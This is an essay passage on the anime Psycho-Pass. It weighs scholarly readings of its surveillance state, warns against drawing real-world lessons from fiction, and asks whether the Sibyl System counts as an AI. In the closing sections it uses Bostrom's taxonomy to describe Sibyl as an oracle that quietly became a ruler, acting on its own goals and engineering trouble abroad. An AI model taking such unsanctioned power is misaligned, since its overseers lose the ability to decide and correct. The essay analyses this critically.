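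Other scholars share Hourigan's doubt that the country is a plain dystopia. Harly and Limanta (2021), in *The Paradoxical World of Psycho-Pass Anime Series*, find elements of both utopia and dystopia. Sanchez (2018), in *Psychiatric Disability, the Human Monster, and the World of Psycho-Pass*, notes that much dystopian fiction treats freedom as the greatest good, but this series weighs it against the happiness of the majority. These readings are closer to Urobuchi's stated aim than readings that treat the series simply as an attack on surveillance.

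In *Mindless happiness*, Filippo Cervelli argues that the society in *Psycho-Pass* is dystopian because its citizens have given up critical thought in return for a stable life. They live in what he calls a never-ending present, facing the same problems repeatedly without solving any. He connects this to Japan after the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and to worries about censorship there. Sanchez compares the treatment of latent criminals with Japan's history of confining mental patients and teaching disabled children in separate schools.

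Cervelli may be too hard on the citizens. In the fourteenth episode, Ginoza says that nobody needs to be wary of strangers any more because the scanners have checked them. People who eat in restaurants trust food inspectors in the same way, and we don't usually call them thoughtless. But Sibyl's citizens lack an independent inspector, and they couldn't easily appoint one.

A scholar can be right about what happens in the series and why, and still have shown nothing about real governments.

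### The warning against fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, named the mistake of generalizing from fictional evidence in a 2003 talk. LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected to write fiction. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complains that more than half the time when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, somebody brings up the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

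People can make this mistake without believing the story is true. A novelist has to choose one future and describe it in detail, without saying how likely it is. The details make that future easier to picture, so it seems more likely, but each extra detail makes it less likely. If a future depends on five independent events, each with an even chance of happening, the chance of all five is about 3%.

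A story's ideas can also reappear in what looks like a forecast. In 2015 the Japanese broadcaster NHK showed a documentary series about the future that included a drama set in 2045. Nakamura points out how much the drama resembles *Psycho-Pass*. Its hero has an AI assistant like Akane's, in almost the same shade of blue-green. Whether or not the drama's makers borrowed from the anime, a viewer who saw both might think that two independent sources agreed about the future.

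Lee, the law student who compares Sibyl with COMPAS, defends learning from fiction as "preventive" because it lets people imagine how law might fail before it does. He contrasts this with the *Titanic*, which had to sink before governments required enough lifeboats for everyone.

The *Titanic* also provides a better example than Lee's. In 1886 the journalist W. T. Stead published a story about a liner that sinks with too few lifeboats, and warned that this would happen if ships kept sailing without enough of them. In 1912 he died on the *Titanic*, which had lifeboat places for about 1,200 of the roughly 2,200 people on board. Stead's ship was imaginary, but his readers could have gone to any harbour and compared the number of lifeboat places with the number of passengers.

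Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to a warning like Stead's, because the evidence for it is outside the story. Readers can also check parts of *Psycho-Pass* against outside evidence, such as experiments and police records on whether real officers defer to their software as Ginoza does. They can't check the riots this way, because no existing country depends on mind-reading scanners.

### One scene, read in two ways

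In "Saint's Supper", Akane's Dominator won't fire at Makishima, and he kills her friend Yuki.

The scene is no evidence that police software will leave real officers helpless in front of murderers. Urobuchi invented both the killer whom the scanners can't read and the gun that nobody on the spot can override, and he chose to bring them together.

The scene is more useful as a test of a principle. Suppose someone proposes that police officers should use force only when the system permits it, because officers can be angry, prejudiced or mistaken. If the principle is meant to hold in every case, one possible exception refutes it, however unlikely. The story of Algy, who pays his speeding fine the day before he speeds, is also a test of this kind, so it doesn't matter that motorists hardly ever do that.

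Urobuchi could also have written the opposite scene, in which an officer is certain that a harmless man is about to kill somebody, she pulls the trigger, and the lock saves his life. That would be an equally good counterexample to the principle that officers should always be free to fire. The two scenes leave room for compromises, such as an override that an officer may use but must justify afterwards. We can't tell from either scene how often an override would save someone like Yuki and how often it would kill someone harmless, because that depends on real police work.

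Viewers also have reason to be cautious about how strongly they react. By this point they have watched Makishima for several episodes and know that he is guilty, and they see Yuki, the heroine's friend, die on screen. An officer in a real emergency rarely has that much certainty, and scenes in which a lock saves someone are less memorable.

### What the plot takes for granted

Even as a test of principles, the story depends on things that the writers simply decided.

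| What the plot assumes | What depends on it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners work on nearly everyone | The question of whether it is fair to act on a correct forecast | Sibyl's mistakes are enough to condemn it |
| Peace follows | Akane's reason for keeping the secret, and the comparison with Hobbes | Most of the case for putting up with Sibyl disappears |
| One system holds all the power | The lack of any appeal, and the danger of switching Sibyl off | People could turn to a court or to another employer |
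| Some people can't be scored | Makishima's murders, and the way Sibyl recruits | Sibyl needs other members, but somebody still has to judge them |

The assumption about scanners is that a machine can read distress from a distance and that distress leads to crime. Sanchez argues that the series treats mental illness as if it were contagious and dangerous, and she cites research that finds little evidence of a link between mental illness and violence. Substance abuse and family history seem to be among the factors that matter for violence. Accepting both parts of the assumption for the sake of the story is not a reason to believe the second about real people.

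Even within the story, the assumption that the scanners made Japan peaceful is shaky. Sibyl's Japan also has full employment, closed borders and about a tenth of its former population, and any of these might reduce crime. Nobody has compared it with a similar country without scanners. The riots show that removing the scanners suddenly is dangerous, but not that they made the country peaceful in the first place.

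The assumption that one system holds all the power is the most realistic of the four, because it can come true gradually. Employers who buy the same hiring software can reach the same decisions about applicants without a government ordering them to.

Finally, real people whom a system can't score tend to be worse off for it. Millions of Americans have no credit record, often because they are young or poor, and lenders usually refuse them loans. In *Psycho-Pass*, the unscorable get away with murder and may be invited to govern, so any lesson drawn from Makishima about people who don't fit the data will probably be backwards.

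### Is Sibyl an AI?

Scholars disagree on what to call Sibyl. Lee treats it as an all-seeing AI, and Holthaus calls it a computer system. Santy and Soelistyo prefer "cyborg system", Alam calls it "not entirely artificial", and Siddiqui says it "may or may not" count as an AI.

Siddiqui writes that people generally expect an AI to perform tasks without human intervention, make its own decisions, and learn and improve. Sibyl does all of these things, but so does Akane, so the list can't settle whether Sibyl is an AI without some account of what makes a thing artificial. The European Union's AI Act requires an AI system to be "machine-based", but that leaves open whether linked brains in a tank are a machine.

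Whether the Sibyl System counts as artificial could depend on where its brains came from. In 2022 researchers at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, reported that about 800,000 living brain cells in a dish had got better at a simple version of the video game *Pong*. One could reasonably call that dish artificial, since people grew the cells for the purpose. Toma, by contrast, had a childhood and a career and committed his murders before he became part of any system.

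The number of people Sibyl judges complicates this, however. Santy and Soelistyo quote Chief Kasei's explanation that Sibyl has 247 members and that about 200 of them, connected at any one time, can judge everyone in the country. If the population is about 12 million, each brain is responsible for 60,000 people. Even if Sibyl updated each person's reading only once an hour, each brain would have to judge about 17 people a second, which is too fast for anyone to deliberate. Either ordinary machinery does the routine scoring and the members handle exceptions like Makishima, or the members' brains compute the scores without conscious thought.

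Sibyl is therefore probably best described as a largely automatic system with a human committee in charge. The grieving bus driver who scores 120 deals only with the automatic part, and his experience would be much the same without the committee, so the story is a fair illustration of what it is like to live under a score.

The story is a poor guide to how a ruling AI would think. Developers can copy a trained model, give it the same case a thousand times and retrain it if they dislike the answers. Akane bargains with a committee that needs her and might have to replace her. We can learn something about committees from her success, but we can't infer that a trained model would give way for the same reasons or enjoy power as Toma does.

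Some of Sibyl's failures don't depend on what it is made of. At the nuclear-waste centre, low readings hid the inmates' deaths. The same thing could happen under a human ministry, a trained model or a simple spreadsheet, because managers who gain from good readings will find ways to produce them.

### An oracle that became a ruler

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies advanced AI by what it would do. An *oracle* answers questions, a *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a *sovereign* acts on its own in pursuit of some broad, long-term goal. Bostrom's sovereign doesn't have to govern anybody, unlike Hobbes's. A simple example would be a program that traded shares for decades with no instruction except to make money.

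The sibyls of the ancient world were oracles. Rome kept a collection of prophecies called the Sibylline Books, which its priests consulted only when the Senate told them to. The Senate then decided how to respond.

Sibyl still sometimes behaves like an oracle, as when it rates Akane for different employers and she chooses among them. A genie is harder to find. Even the Dominator, which responds when an officer aims it, is not one, because Sibyl gives the commands. Sibyl decides that a target should die, and the officer carries out the order and waits for the next.

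Sibyl is a sovereign in both Bostrom's sense and Hobbes's. It pursues an open-ended goal, a peaceful and happy society, without waiting for anyone's instructions. It engineers trouble in a foreign country so that the country will need it, and it seeks out new members. Its citizens, however, mostly think of it as a very good oracle.

Bostrom warned that an oracle that only answers questions could still be dangerous, since whoever controlled it could use the answers to gain enormous power. Sibyl suggests that an oracle can also become a ruler without anybody rebuilding it. A counsellor who receives the bus driver's score of 120 can talk to him and conclude that he is grieving, but if the law says that anyone who scores 120 must be detained, the same score determines what happens to him.

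One way to tell the difference in a real system is to look at what officials can do when they disagree with it. Judges in Kentucky could set the risk scores aside, and many did, so the scores remained advice. An Inspector may decline to shoot, but she can't declare a man who scores 120 harmless and send him home.
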